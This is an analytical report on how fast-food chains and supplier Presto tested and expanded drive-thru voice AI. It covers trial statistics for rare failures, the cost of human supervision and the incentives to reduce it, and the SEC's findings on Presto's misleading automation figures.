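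McDonald's is testing its voice AI, Archy, in five restaurants in the Chicago area, where the chain has its headquarters. Techlicious notes that this location is convenient for monitoring the test closely. The location is also a reason to expect that the restaurants will get unusually good support. McDonald's has not named the restaurants, according to The Washington Times (2026), so outside researchers would have trouble sending mystery shoppers.

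In September 2026, less than four months after it revealed the test, McDonald's told investors that it would deploy ArchIQ, the wider system that includes Archy, at scale. In its press release, *McDonald's Advances NEXT Strategy To Become First Choice for More Customers* (2026), the company promises to sequence the work in each market according to "franchisee capacity and investment returns". It expects franchisees to recover their investment in the wider restaurant program in four years, after its own support, according to *McDonald's bets $8.5 billion on a productivity makeover* (Estrada, 2026). These published financial targets can help a franchisee decide whether to invest, but they don't set a standard for order accuracy.

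McDonald's says Archy is more than 90% accurate but hasn't explained how it measures this. A franchise owner quoted in ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026) claimed in June that 90% of orders needed no human help. The two figures are close enough that they may be the same measurement under different names.

McDonald's may also have begun preparing for expansion before it had the results, by installing the Google computing equipment across its US restaurants. The Washington Times attributes that claim to a franchisee's post on X. Even if the claim is true, the installation doesn't commit the chain to voice ordering, since ArchIQ also manages stock and monitors kitchen equipment. McDonald's abandoned its earlier trial with IBM and could do the same again. A US rollout that starts in 2027 also leaves time for a regional step, if the company chooses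 to include one.

None of the three chains appears to have published the accuracy or intervention rate at which it would expand or stop expanding. They may well have internal targets. Franchisees have the strongest reason to ask for these targets, because they pay for the refunds.

### Failures too rare for a trial to show

A trial can measure common mistakes, such as wrong side dishes, fairly quickly. Rare ones are much harder. Suppose that in one order out of 100,000, the software overlooks a customer's remark about an allergy. The chance that this happens at least once in a trial of 10,000 orders is

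1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

so the trial has about a 90% chance of ending without a single case. Now put the same software in 900 restaurants, about as many as Taco Bell has automated, and let each take 300 orders a day. Together they take 270,000 orders, and the software overlooks an allergy almost three times a day.

When a trial has no failures, the rule of three gives a quick limit on how common they could still be. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* orders without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were any higher, the trial would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

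The table applies the rule to trials of different sizes, again with 300 orders a day per restaurant.

| Orders without a failure | 95% upper bound | Time five restaurants need | Failures a day across 900 restaurants, at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1 week | 81 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | about 2 months | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | almost 2 years | fewer than 1 |

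A chain that expands after a week without a serious failure in five restaurants can't rule out dozens of them a day, although the true rate may be far below the bound. One serious failure in the trial raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the crew and the reviewers together catch only half of them, a trial with no known failures has a bound of 6/*n*. An overlooked allergy remark is particularly hard to notice, because the order looks normal and most customers who receive it will have no reaction.

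Orders from the same restaurant share a menu, a microphone and many of the same customers, so 100,000 orders from five restaurants are weaker evidence than 100,000 independent orders. For faults that depend on the site, such as Susskind's pizza bug, the chain should count restaurants instead of orders. The approximation 3/*n* is too rough for so few restaurants, and the exact 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If five restaurants chosen at random all work well, up to 45% of the chain's restaurants could still have a serious local fault. With 36 restaurants, the number Wendy's had in 2024, the bound falls to 8%. Neither chain seems to have chosen its restaurants at random, so the uncertainty is larger than these bounds.

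A chain can learn more about a rare failure by testing the situation in which it occurs than by running the same number of ordinary orders. Suppose one order in 200 includes a remark about an allergy. Developers could play the software 3,000 varied recordings of such remarks. If it passes all of them to a worker, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is one remark in 1,000, or one missed remark per 200,000 orders. Reaching the same bound with ordinary orders would take 600,000 orders without a miss. The recordings have to resemble what real customers say, including customers who never use the word "allergy".

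### Adding restaurants and reducing supervision

A chain that expands its voice AI must decide how many restaurants will use the system and how closely people will supervise it in each one. Good trial results may support adding restaurants without supporting less supervision, because people were correcting the software during the trial.

In the earlier invented example, 20% of orders go wrong in conversation and the crew catches three-quarters of the errors, so a restaurant with 300 orders a day sends 15 wrong orders to the kitchen. If the chain adds 100 restaurants with equally attentive crews, each of them also sends about 15. More customers are exposed to errors, but each customer's risk stays the same, and the chain gets more data. If the chain instead gives the crews so much other work that they catch only half as many errors, each restaurant sends 37 or 38 wrong orders a day, and the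 people who would have noticed the increase are busy with other work.

If a chain adds restaurants and reduces supervision at the same time, and complaints rise, it won't know which change caused the increase. It can also reduce supervision without deciding to, by adding restaurants faster than it adds support staff.

PYMNTS reports that handoffs fell by half at Checkers and Rally's. That could be a reason to add restaurants, but it doesn't show that the crew can stop listening, because the remaining handoffs may include the orders that most need a person.

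McDonald's expects Archy to eventually save a typical restaurant at least 50 labor hours a week, or about seven a day. Chief financial officer Ian Borden said the aim isn't to reduce staffing, and that employees could spend the time on hospitality or on tasks such as breading chicken by hand, according to CBS News' *McDonald's pushes $8.5 billion modernization with more tech and hand-breaded chicken*. That could benefit customers, but an employee who is breading chicken can't easily correct an order. McDonald's could add Archy to hundreds of restaurants and still have a worker listening in each, but to save all 50 hours, it would probably have to decide that nobody needs to listen full-time.

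The safer sequence is to expand with full supervision first, and reduce it later in restaurants whose own results justify it.

### A criterion for reducing supervision

A chain could reduce supervision in steps. For example, a crew member might listen to all of a restaurant's first 10,000 orders, and only at busy times after that. The system also needs to meet a performance target before each step, because a schedule based only on order counts would reduce supervision even if the results were bad.

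The criterion might look like this. The numbers are suggestions, and a chain would adjust them to its own costs.

| | Reduce supervision if | Restore it if |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders sent to the kitchen | The rate is at most 2 points higher in restaurants that try less supervision | A weekly sample of 100 orders contains 11 or more errors |
| Software and menu | Neither changed substantially during the test | Either changes substantially, for at least the next 1,000 orders |
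| Staffing | Someone on every shift can step in within seconds | Nobody on the shift can |
| Serious failures | The software passed every known allergy remark and implausible quantity to a worker | It misses one |

The first row requires an experiment, because results from fully supervised restaurants can't show how the system performs with less supervision. The chain can estimate the worst case beforehand by adding the share of orders the crew corrected to the share of wrong orders it missed. In the example above, 15% plus 5% is 20%, which is far too high to run the software unsupervised.

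If the worst case is acceptable, the chain could pick half of its restaurants at random and assign the listeners in those restaurants other work for a few weeks. Reviewers would then compare recordings with the orders sent to the kitchen in both halves. If 5% of orders are wrong in both halves, checking about 1,500 orders in each gives an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that less supervision raises the error rate by no more than two percentage points. At two minutes an order, checking all 3,000 would take 100 hours. The chain would need to check more orders if only a few restaurants took part, since errors within a restaurant tend to have the same cause.

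After the change, the weekly sample serves as an alarm, triggered by 11 or more errors in 100 orders. If 5% of orders are normally wrong, this will happen in only about 1% of weeks. If a fault raises the error rate to 15%, the sample has about a 90% chance of triggering the alarm in the first week. Across 900 restaurants, there would be about ten false alarms a week, each leading to a few shifts of closer listening at one restaurant. Reviewing the weekly sample takes over three hours per restaurant, or $60 at $18 an hour.

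A weekly sample is too small to catch rare but serious failures, so those need a separate rule. If the system misses even one customer's mention of an allergy, the chain should restore human supervision in every restaurant with the same software version, because the others can fail in the same way.

The rules should also make it easier to restore supervision than to reduce it. A chain's head office can take weeks to review the evidence for a reduction, but a shift manager who hears three wrong orders in ten minutes should be able to put someone back on the headset without asking anyone. If nobody is free to monitor the software, the manager should be able to turn it off and have an employee take the orders.

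## How does the cost of supervision push companies to reduce it?

A company that pays people to listen to every order spends money checking correct orders as well as wrong ones. Suppose listening to an order costs $0.25. If 20% of orders go wrong and the listener catches every error, the company pays $1.25 per error caught. If better software cuts the error rate to 3%, it pays $8.33, slightly more than the $8 that a wrong order cost in the earlier handoff example. At that rate, paying someone to catch wrong side dishes loses money, though orders that mention allergies still justify some protection.

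Companies have a good reason to reduce supervision once the software makes few mistakes. Some suppliers can also gain by reducing it too soon, because they save on agents' wages and don't pay for the remade food.

### What off-site agents cost one restaurant

Imagine a restaurant that takes 250 orders a day through voice AI backed by off-site agents. Each order uses 2.5 minutes of paid agent time, including checking and waiting for the next car, and an agent costs $6 an hour. These figures are invented. Over a 30-day month, the agents cost

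250 × 2.5/60 × $6 × 30 = $1,875

or $0.25 an order. Presto, the supplier whose agents typed in orders from abroad, claimed to save each restaurant $3,000 a month, according to *Robots Work the Drive-Thru*. In the example, the agents' wages use up almost two-thirds of that saving. The remaining $1,125 has to cover the software, equipment and support, the supplier's profit and whatever the franchisee gains.

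The cost also depends on how busy the restaurant is. Checkers and Rally's system takes 1.1 million orders a month, PYMNTS reports, or about 105 a day at each of some 350 restaurants. Having agents supervise every order would cost about $790 a month at one of these restaurants, compared with $2,140 at a restaurant with Bojangles' volume. A supplier that charges both restaurants the same monthly fee earns less from the busier one.

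Better software lowers this bill slowly if agents keep listening. An agent has to follow the whole conversation to know whether an order is right, so an order that the software enters by itself can take as much of the agent's time as one the agent types. If *a* is the share of orders the software enters alone, and *s* is the fraction of the usual agent time that such an order still takes, the monthly cost is

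$1,875 × (1 − *a* + *a* × *s*)

| Orders the software enters alone | Agents follow each of them in full (*s* = 1) | An agent follows two at once (*s* = 0.5) | Agents ignore them (*s* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,875 | $1,875 | $1,875 |
| 30% | $1,875 | $1,594 | $1,313 |
| 46% | $1,875 | $1,444 | $1,013 |
| 80% | $1,875 | $1,125 | $375 |

If each agent can follow two automated orders at once, improving the software from 46% to 80% saves the supplier $319 a month per restaurant. Telling the agents to ignore automated orders saves $431 with the software still at 46%. Removing the agents saves $1,444, because the crew then has to handle whatever the software can't finish.

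### Labor savings promised to franchisees

Franchisees mostly buy voice AI to save on labor. Labor accounts for about 30% of an average restaurant's sales, according to an estimate in Presto Automation's *Prospectus Supplement No. 1* (2023). Presto told Restaurant Business that its customers saved five to 10 labor hours a day by using fewer workers or giving them other work. At $18 an hour, that is worth $2,700 to $5,400 a month. In *OfOne*, Proschek and Edwards promise that their rival product will save the typical owner $60,000 a year, or a little over nine hours of labor a day at the same wage.

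These are sales claims. In a testimonial Presto published, a Hardee's district manager reports reaching "five labor hours saved on the schedule" but doesn't say whether she means per day or per week. Five hours a day would be worth $2,700 a month, close to the advertised $3,000, while five hours a week would be worth about $390 a month.

A restaurant gets these savings only if somebody stops taking orders. Paying a crew member $18 an hour only to monitor orders, at the same 2.5 minutes per order, would cost $5,625 a month, nearly twice the saving Presto advertised. The restaurant can therefore afford crew supervision only as a side task, and people who listen while doing other work miss more errors. With off-site agents, the restaurant can cut the order taker's hours and somebody still monitors each order, but the supplier has to pay that person.

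Rising wages make the promised savings more valuable. Xavier Casanova, then Presto's chief executive, told investors in November 2023 that California's new minimum-wage laws were putting "a lot of pressure on these operators" to automate, according to Insider Monkey's *Presto Automation, Inc. (NASDAQ:PRST) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). For a restaurant that saves 5.5 hours a day, each extra dollar in the hourly wage adds $165 a month to the saving, but it also raises the cost of having the crew listen.

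### Suppliers' margins

Presto didn't publish a standard price, but its sales forecasts imply a fee of roughly $1,600 to $1,670 a month per restaurant. In May 2024 its interim chief executive, Gee Lefevre, valued nearly 500 possible restaurants at almost $10 million a year and another 1,300 at about $25 million, according to StatementDog's *Presto Automation Inc (PRST) 2024 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of a call with investors.

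A supplier charging that fee would lose more than $200 a month on the restaurant in the example, counting only the cost of the agents. Presto's real costs were probably lower. In an October 2023 report, when agents still entered most orders, it described itself as close to profitable at the level of a single restaurant. But it warned in the same report that expanding to more restaurants would mean hiring more agents unless it needed fewer of them or made them more efficient. Most software companies become more profitable as they grow because serving another customer costs them little, but a supplier with an agent on every order has to pay more in wages as orders increase.

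Casanova expected margins to improve "as the need for humans is less and less," according to Insider Monkey. He described improving them by using cheap labor efficiently across many restaurants and by having the software take more orders alone. Sharing agents between restaurants helps because an agent assigned to a single restaurant for 16 hours a day would cost $2,880 a month, however few cars came. Sharing helps less at noon, when every restaurant in a time zone is busy.

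Removing the agents moves some of their work to the crew. If the share of orders the crew has to take over rises from 15% to 20%, they handle 12 or 13 more orders a day. At two minutes each, those orders cost the restaurant about $225 a month in wages. The restaurant takes 7,500 orders a month and each wrong one costs it $8, so every additional percentage point of wrong orders costs another $600 a month. The supplier saves $1,444 a month by removing the agents if the software was entering 46% of orders alone.

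Removing the agents therefore saves the supplier and the restaurant money overall if wrong orders rise by no more than about two percentage points. The supplier alone saves $1,444 even if wrong orders rise by ten points, until the restaurant notices and cancels. A contract could bring their interests closer by requiring the supplier to refund part of its fee when accuracy falls, but someone would then have to measure accuracy.

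### Investors' growth targets

The cost of the agents becomes more urgent as a company adds restaurants. In November 2023, Presto told investors that its voice product was live in more than 400 restaurants and that it aimed for 1,200 by the end of 2024 and 2,600 by the end of 2025. About 350 of the live locations were Checkers restaurants, which used Hi Auto's system.

If Presto had kept those and reached 1,200 restaurants, about 850 would have used its own system. A restaurant like the one in the example needs 73 hours of agent time a week, or 1.8 full-time agents, so 850 restaurants would need roughly 1,550 agents. In June 2023 Presto had 149 contractors, mostly agents. A company short of money could hardly hire ten times as many, so the growth plan depended on automation. Casanova said the software took fewer than 30% of orders by itself and that he was aiming for 50% by mid-2024.

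On the call, analyst Mike Latimore of Northland Capital Markets asked whether the target of 1,200 restaurants would mean about $25 million in annual revenue. Brian Dobson, an analyst at Chardan Capital Markets, asked how margins would change as Presto cut back on human intervention or avoided adding agents for new restaurants. These are ordinary questions for investors to ask, and they give a supplier an incentive to report less human work.

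The targets were also far beyond what Presto could deliver. By the end of March 2024, it had installed its own system in 202 restaurants, of which 163 were live, and Checkers had another 347, according to Presto Automation's *Form 10-Q* (2024). To reach 1,200 by December, it would have had to add 72 restaurants a month, more than twice its average of about 30 over the winter. Suri, a Presto executive, had counted fewer than 1,000 drive-thrus with such systems across the industry when he told Restaurant Business that there would be tens of thousands within two years. The main US chains now have about 2,000.

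### Competition for contracts

A supplier has to win customers repeatedly, even within one chain. In 2023, the owner of Carl's Jr. and Hardee's ran about 243 restaurants itself. Its franchisees ran about 2,532 and decided independently whether to buy. Presto warned investors that restaurants might switch to a cheaper competitor, and named Google, Hi Auto, IBM and SoundHound among its rivals. A rival that needed no human agents could undercut a fee of $1,650 by hundreds of dollars and still make more on each restaurant.

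Presto soon had to compete with its own supplier, Hi Auto. It had been reselling Hi Auto's system to Checkers and passing on to Hi Auto almost two-thirds of what the restaurants paid. In January 2024 the companies agreed that from May 1 each could compete for Checkers' business. Presto therefore risked losing nearly two-thirds of the restaurants where it had installed voice AI, and Hi Auto now has the Checkers contract.

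Franchisees can compare prices and promised labor savings more easily than accuracy, because suppliers rarely publish comparable accuracy figures. A supplier that spends more on supervision may therefore struggle to show potential customers the benefit. Presto's trials typically lasted three to 12 months and its contracts 12 to 36 months, so a supplier could supervise closely during a trial and reduce supervision once the franchisee had signed. Nothing in the filings shows that Presto planned this. Franchisees could guard against it by writing the level of supervision into the contract.

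Competition doesn't always favor less supervision. The AI phone-answering service heytruffle (2026) promotes to restaurants the human team that reviews calls and improves its system every week. Weekly review costs much less than following each call live, so this example only partly contradicts the pressure to cut supervision. But Presto also promotes "advanced human supervision" on an undated marketing page, alongside the claim that restaurant staff don't have to step in on up to 95% of orders. That combination appeals to restaurants because the supplier pays for the supervision.

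### Presto's move away from agents

Presto began in 2008 with tablets that diners used to pay at their tables. It became a public company in September 2022 by merging with a company formed to raise money and buy a business. The deal brought in about $55.5 million from investors. According to the SEC, Presto wanted investors to see it as a technology company with large growth potential, and it promoted its voice product more than the tablets that earned nearly all its revenue.

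Its own voice system then went through these stages:

| Period | Restaurants covered | Orders that agents entered | Orders that the software entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| From September 2022 | Users of the original version | All | None |
| June to December 2023 | A pilot of a newer version | About 70% | About 30%, with agents available to correct them |
| March 2024 | 55 with the newest version | About 54% | About 46%, with people still supervising |
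| May 2024 | An initial test location for "Pure AI" | None | All except those the crew took over |

The 46% figure covers only a third of the 163 live restaurants. In the others, agents still had to intervene in every order. If all 163 were equally busy, Presto's software entered only about 16% of orders, and a person could still correct those.

In the *Form 10-Q*, Presto said it expected more automation and "continuing to optimize human intervention" to let it keep orders accurate while making a profit at each restaurant ("site margin"). It also listed the number of agents it needed among the main risks to its business.

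By then Presto was close to running out of money. It expected its cash to last only until May 15, 2024, and depended on lenders who had agreed not to act on its loan defaults. It was closing the tablet business, although the voice product brought in only 17% of revenue, or $0.8 million for the quarter. It had laid off 17% of its full-time employees in November and began cutting another 18% of its workforce in March. On May 21, Presto Automation (2024) reported a quarterly loss of $18.1 million. A further $3 million from investors had extended its funding to June 15.

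The agents' wages were a small part of that loss. Presto reported them in a cost category that also covered tablets, installation and product support, and that totaled $1.6 million for the quarter. Even if all of it had gone to agents, removing them would have cut the $15.3 million operating loss by about a tenth. General and administrative expenses, including lawyers and auditors, were $10.8 million. Removing the agents couldn't have saved the company by itself, but it could have made each restaurant profitable for Presto and given new investors a reason to fund more of them. Lefevre said on the May call that gradually eliminating agents would improve margins and help Presto become profitable sooner.

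Presto announced Pure AI, the version without agents, on May 7, 2024. Lefevre explained the change in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*: "We've changed its confidence intervals to let it go further down the road." In other words, Presto let the software continue with orders at a lower confidence level.

Lowering the confidence threshold somewhat makes sense when agents leave, because help becomes more expensive. Suppose agents and crew members each get 5% of orders wrong. At $0.25 an order, the earlier cost rule calls for an agent whenever the software's chance of error exceeds 8.1%. Interrupting a crew member costs $0.60, which raises that limit to 12.5%. An order with a 10% chance of error, such as one for coleslaw instead of fries, would have gone to an agent before the change but now stays with the software. Customers get slightly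 more wrong orders even if Presto sets the new threshold perfectly, and Presto hasn't explained how it chose that threshold.

### Do people prevent the software from learning?

Lefevre gave reasons besides cost for the change. He argued that agents who stepped in too soon made the software look less capable than it was and kept it from handling unusual orders, which he considered the way to improve it.

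Presto warned the restaurants in the test that Pure AI would probably perform worse at first and then improve quickly. The warning was fair, and the restaurants could weigh it before taking part. Their customers had no such choice, although a drop in performance would affect them most directly.

The first results seemed to support Lefevre. On the May 22 call, he reported that "AI efficiency" had risen from about 50% to about 80% at the initial test location, far more than Presto had expected. He didn't define the term, and no analyst asked a question on the call. It probably means the share of orders completed without a person, since the starting point is close to the 46% of orders that the software was entering alone elsewhere.

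There are at least two ways to get from 50% to 80% without improving the software:

- The software could already finish 80 of every 100 orders correctly, but agents took over 30 of those unnecessarily. Removing the agents then reveals what it could do all along.
- The software could finish only 65 correctly. With nobody to stop it, it also completes 15 wrong ones, and the crew takes the other 20.

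Lefevre's argument is right in the first case. In the second, 15 more customers in every hundred get the wrong food, but the efficiency figure is the same. Some learning may also have contributed to the rise, but Presto reported it only two weeks after announcing that a live test was under way, so much of it probably came from letting the software continue for longer. Restaurant Dive asked Presto how it had made its technology autonomous enough to work without agents, and got no reply.

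Seven months earlier, in its 2023 annual report, Presto had argued almost the opposite. It said the agents were a competitive advantage because they made orders more accurate and produced data for training the software. Both arguments can be true at different stages. Training a new system requires many examples of correct orders, which agents supply. Once the system is more capable, it also has to attempt difficult orders, which it can't do if an agent always takes over at the first sign of difficulty.

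But the supplier of even a capable system needs to know when it was wrong. If the system enters coleslaw as an extra side and nobody checks, training on that order could reinforce the mistake. The crew might correct the order at the window, but the supplier can learn from the correction only if somebody records it and connects it to the original conversation.

A supplier can let the software practice on whole orders without giving up these checks. Agents could listen silently and step in only after the software reads the order back, so the customer would still get the right food. The main drawback is that undoing a long, mistaken order takes time while other cars wait.

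Presto tested a similar setup, which it called unsupervised AI. The software led the order, and agents joined from a shared pool only when problems came up. Lefevre had worried that agents would have too little time to read an order already in progress, but he reported that they could join successfully. Efficiency at the test location rose from about 45% to 70%. By Presto's own account, the software could get more practice while agents remained available. The learning argument therefore supports having agents step in later but not removing them altogether, which only the cost argument supports.

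Lefevre still expected human agents to keep a crucial role. He described four settings, ranging from Pure AI to orders led by agents, plus a "snooze" button that lets a restaurant take orders manually during a rush. Presto planned to let restaurants change settings by time of day. A restaurant could, for example, use agents at lunchtime, when the crew is too busy to help, and Pure AI in the quiet afternoon. This is a sensible way to spend a limited supervision budget if restaurants consider how many errors get through in each setting as well as what the agents cost.

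### What the SEC found

The SEC's case concerned what Presto told investors about its technology between November 2021 and May 2023. In five registration statements, Presto claimed that its product eliminated human order taking, although agents entered every order that its own system took.

Presto also reported that over 95% of orders needed no intervention, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If agents abroad had typed all 250 of a restaurant's daily orders and the crew had helped with 12, Presto's method would still have given a "non-intervention" rate of 95%. Even by that definition, Presto later disclosed an average of 85% for its own system, with 95% or more only at certain restaurants.

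Presto executives recognized the problem at the time. In October 2022, one warned colleagues against using the term "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023, another objected that Presto was advertising high accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto began to correct the record in October 2023, after it learned of the SEC's investigation. An analyst who covered the stock had thought the figures included all human help, and learned otherwise only from a filing that November.

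In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto, ordering it not to commit further violations. The SEC imposed no fine after considering the company's poor finances, its cooperation and the corrections it had made. The main charge required only negligence, so the order doesn't establish that Presto set out to deceive anyone.

This outcome may not deter other suppliers much, although the investigation probably added to Presto's legal bills. The case shows how investors' interest in automation can distort the figures a restaurant sees. Presto used the same kind of non-intervention rate in its marketing. A franchisee who took it to mean the software worked alone would have badly underestimated the risk of removing the agents.

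During the period the SEC examined, people were involved in far more of Presto's orders than investors believed. The SEC did not find that Presto had supervised too little. Its findings end a year before Pure AI and don't cover whether customers got the right food.

### Did orders get worse without the agents?

Presto doesn't appear to have published order accuracy for the same restaurants before and after it removed the agents. In its May 2024 results, the company described Pure AI as "successfully piloted", but also said it would expand it "once successful". Lefevre told Restaurant Business that Pure AI's efficiency was significantly higher than with agents, but declined to give exact numbers. The later figure of 80% came from one location and probably measures completion rather than accuracy.

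Presto then stopped reporting publicly. Nasdaq suspended trading in its shares in August 2024, and the next month the company filed to end its SEC registration, which ended its duty to publish regular reports. The business survived as Presto Phoenix, with backing from Remus Capital, the investment firm of its longtime chairman, Krishna Gupta. It raised another $10 million in September 2026 to expand its drive-thru technology, according to QSR Web's *Presto raises $10M to expand drive-thru Voice AI technology* (2026).

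Only one later accuracy figure seems to be public. Fox News' *Dairy Queen's new drive-thrus without humans spark backlash by frustrated customers* reports an unexplained 90% from the time of the Dairy Queen expansion in April 2026. Gupta, now chief executive, described the system in Dairy Queen's announcement as "a smooth human-AI waltz", which could refer to off-site agents or just to the restaurant's crew. Even a clear figure from 2026 would be weak evidence about a decision made two years earlier with older software.

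The filings and interviews show that Presto had a financial motive to remove the agents and that it tested doing so while it was running out of money. They don't show that it acted too early, and Lefevre's claim that agents were taking over orders unnecessarily is plausible. Proving the change premature would require evidence that wrong orders rose by more than the saving could justify (about two percentage points in the example) or that crews couldn't cope with the extra work.

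At the agent costs in the example, Presto could have collected that evidence for about $25 per restaurant by comparing 100 recorded orders a week with what the software entered.

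## Did McDonald's, Taco Bell and Burger King expand too early?

A chain can expand too early by adding restaurants before its software is good enough, or by letting crews stop listening before the software can work unsupervised. Of these three chains, only Taco Bell expanded voice AI from a trial to hundreds of restaurants. It did so before working out when employees should take orders themselves, but they were reportedly still listening to nearly every order the AI took.

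| | McDonald's | Taco Bell | Burger King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to July 2024 | Since about 2022 | Several years, still running |
| Restaurants | 10, later more than 100 | More than 100 in July 2024, more than 900 in November 2026 | 50 to 70 in September 2026 |
| Known supervision | Crews in the first 10 restaurants learned to hold back | Employees monitored nearly every order in 2025 | No clear public account |
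| What went wrong | Accuracy below target, viral mistakes | Absurd orders, repeated questions, uneasy customers | Customers drove away |
| What the company did next | Removed the system and later tested another | Reconsidered where people should take orders, then kept expanding | Began building a way to choose a person |

### McDonald's and IBM

McDonald's started with its own software. It bought Apprente, a company that specialized in voice conversation, in September 2019, and by June 2021 it was testing automated ordering at about 10 restaurants in the Chicago area. *McDonald's tests automated drive-thru order-taking in Chicago area* (Ruggless, 2021) reports that chief executive Chris Kempczinski told investors the system was about 85% accurate and could take about four-fifths of orders. NBC Chicago reported that workers took the remaining fifth. If the 85% refers to the orders the software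 took, the software got about 68% of all orders right by itself.

Kempczinski also said that crews jumped in whenever they heard a question or a pause, so too few orders went through the software. McDonald's trained them to "just keep your hands off the steering wheel, let the computer do its work."

This is the closest any public statement from the three chains comes to showing that a company deliberately reduced intervention. The training made sense because workers who take over too early hide what the software can do, as Presto later argued about its off-site agents. But a pause also suggests that the software is having difficulty. Under the invented costs in the earlier handoff example, a worker should take over any order with more than a 12.5% chance of being wrong. This software was wrong about 15% of the time on average, and probably more often when it hesitated.

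Whether the training did any harm depends on how long crews waited before stepping in. Customers lose only a few seconds when the software asks another question, but they don't get the meal they wanted if crews let it finish a wrong order. McDonald's doesn't appear to have published what it told crews about when to step in, or whether it trained crews in the later restaurants the same way.

Kempczinski wanted outside help to take the technology further, and McDonald's partnered with IBM in October 2021. The following year, the investment firm BTIG put accuracy in the low 80% range at 24 Illinois restaurants. McDonald's wanted at least 95% before broader adoption, Restaurant Dive reported. Going from 82% to 95%, for example, would have meant eliminating almost three-quarters of the errors. BTIG nevertheless thought the software might be ready for wider use later that year.

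The 95% target is an expansion criterion, although the public learned of it through an analyst. It may have been strict, since mystery shoppers found 87% accuracy across the main drive-thru survey in summer 2025, when employees took most orders. The comparison is rough because BTIG's definition of accuracy is unclear.

Customers posted videos of mistakes by McDonald's automated ordering system. One tried to correct a Diet Coke, found nine sweet teas on her order and drove away, according to Fortune (2023). In other videos, the system added ketchup and butter to an ice cream order or picked up orders from nearby cars. A worker following the conversation could have corrected these ordinary product faults, but it is unclear whether anyone was listening, so the videos aren't evidence that McDonald's had cut supervision.

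In June 2024, McDonald's told franchisees by email that it would end its test of automated ordering. Restaurant Business, which obtained the email, reported that the system was in more than 100 restaurants and that McDonald's was ending the test without expanding it. Those restaurants, less than 1% of the chain's US total, had until July 26 to switch the system off.

McDonald's stated reason for ending its drive-thru test with IBM explains little about what went wrong. Mason Smoot, its US restaurant chief, wrote that there had been successes but that McDonald's saw "an opportunity to explore voice ordering solutions more broadly," according to Fortune (2024). McDonald's declined to comment on accuracy. Unnamed sources told CNBC that the system struggled with accents and dialects, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*. IBM described its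 technology as fast and accurate in demanding conditions.

Nation's Restaurant News' *McDonald's is ending its AI drive-thru test with IBM* mentions the missed 95% accuracy target in explaining the decision, but the accuracy figure it cites is a 2022 one from BTIG. The system may have improved over the next two years. Outsiders can't tell how far below the target it still was when the test ended, or whether price or a better offer from another supplier mattered more than accuracy.

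On this evidence, McDonald's did not expand too early. It tested the system for almost three years, apparently never reached its target, and stopped. The US rollout of its next system, which PYMNTS reports will start in 2027, will be a harder test of its caution.

### Taco Bell's expansion

On July 31, 2024, Taco Bell's parent company announced that it would expand voice AI from just over 100 Taco Bell drive-thrus in 13 states to hundreds by the end of the year (Yum! Brands, 2024). An executive cited "over two years of fine tuning and testing" as a reason for confidence.

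Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's digital chief, was more careful. He said the software was accurate enough to give the company real confidence in the benefits, but "we still have a ways to go," according to Restaurant Business' *Taco Bell is expanding drive-thru AI to hundreds of restaurants*. He also said the early tests hadn't lowered labor costs. This makes it less likely that they involved large cuts in crew hours, though franchisees may still have hoped for savings later.

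The chain then grew at a very uneven pace. The weekly figures below are approximate because the companies give only rounded counts.

| Period | Restaurants at the end of it | Added per week |
|---|---|---|
| July to November 2024 | more than 300 | about 14 |
| November 2024 to summer 2025 | 600 | about 8 |
| Summer 2025 to July 2026 | more than 890 | about 6 |
| July to November 2026 | more than 900 | about 1 |
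| November to December 2026 (target) | more than 1,500 | about 80 |

PYMNTS's *Yum! Brands Says It Took 2 Million Voice AI Orders in Q3* gives the 2024 count, and Customer Experience Dive gives the count of 600. To reach its target for the end of 2026, Taco Bell would have to add voice AI to restaurants nearly six times as fast as in its quickest recorded period. That seems unlikely unless it already had hundreds of restaurants ready to start using the system.

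The embarrassing videos came during this growth. In August 2025, people were sharing a clip of a customer seemingly crashing the system by ordering 18,000 cups of water. In another, viewed more than 21.5 million times, a man orders a large Mountain Dew and the software keeps asking what he wants to drink with it, according to BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters*.

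Both are product faults with fairly simple fixes. The water order needed a limit on quantities, and the Mountain Dew order needed a rule to transfer the customer to a worker after the same question fails twice. The Mountain Dew clip also suggests a failure of supervision, because a worker who was listening would have had time to step in. But we can't tell from one clip why nobody did, or how often this happened.

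News coverage compared these failures with two million successful orders. Yum had reported that figure in November 2024, when the system was in just over 300 restaurants. By August 2025 the total must have been much higher, so the coverage made serious failures look more common than they were. However, Yum didn't define "successful", and calculating an error rate also requires a count of failures.

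Mathews told The Wall Street Journal that the software sometimes let him down and sometimes really surprised him. He thought people might be better at taking orders when a restaurant is busy, and said the company would coach its teams on "when it's better to monitor or step in." PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch* reports that he called the question of which tasks to give the software "a very active conversation" with franchisees.

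His remark about busy restaurants could refer to a weakness in the software, such as slow replies when several cars are waiting, or to the crew, who have the least time to listen during a rush. Taco Bell would need better software in the first case, and an extra person on the headset or an employee taking the orders in the second. The company hasn't made clear which problem it had.

No public evidence shows that Taco Bell had shortened supervision before the videos spread. According to a McGraw Hill account based on press reports, employees were monitoring nearly every order. Mystery shoppers had also seen them step in on 30% of orders that January.

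Taco Bell responded by promising to keep "learning, improving, and scaling" the technology, Food On Demand reported. A year later, Yum's technology chief, Jim Dausch, called voice AI a "learning journey" that had required changes to smooth the handoff between software and workers (Kell, 2026, *How KFC and Taco Bell's top technologist is embracing AI and automation*). So the handoff still needed work after the chain had committed to using the technology in hundreds of restaurants. It isn't public whether the changes sent more or fewer orders to workers.

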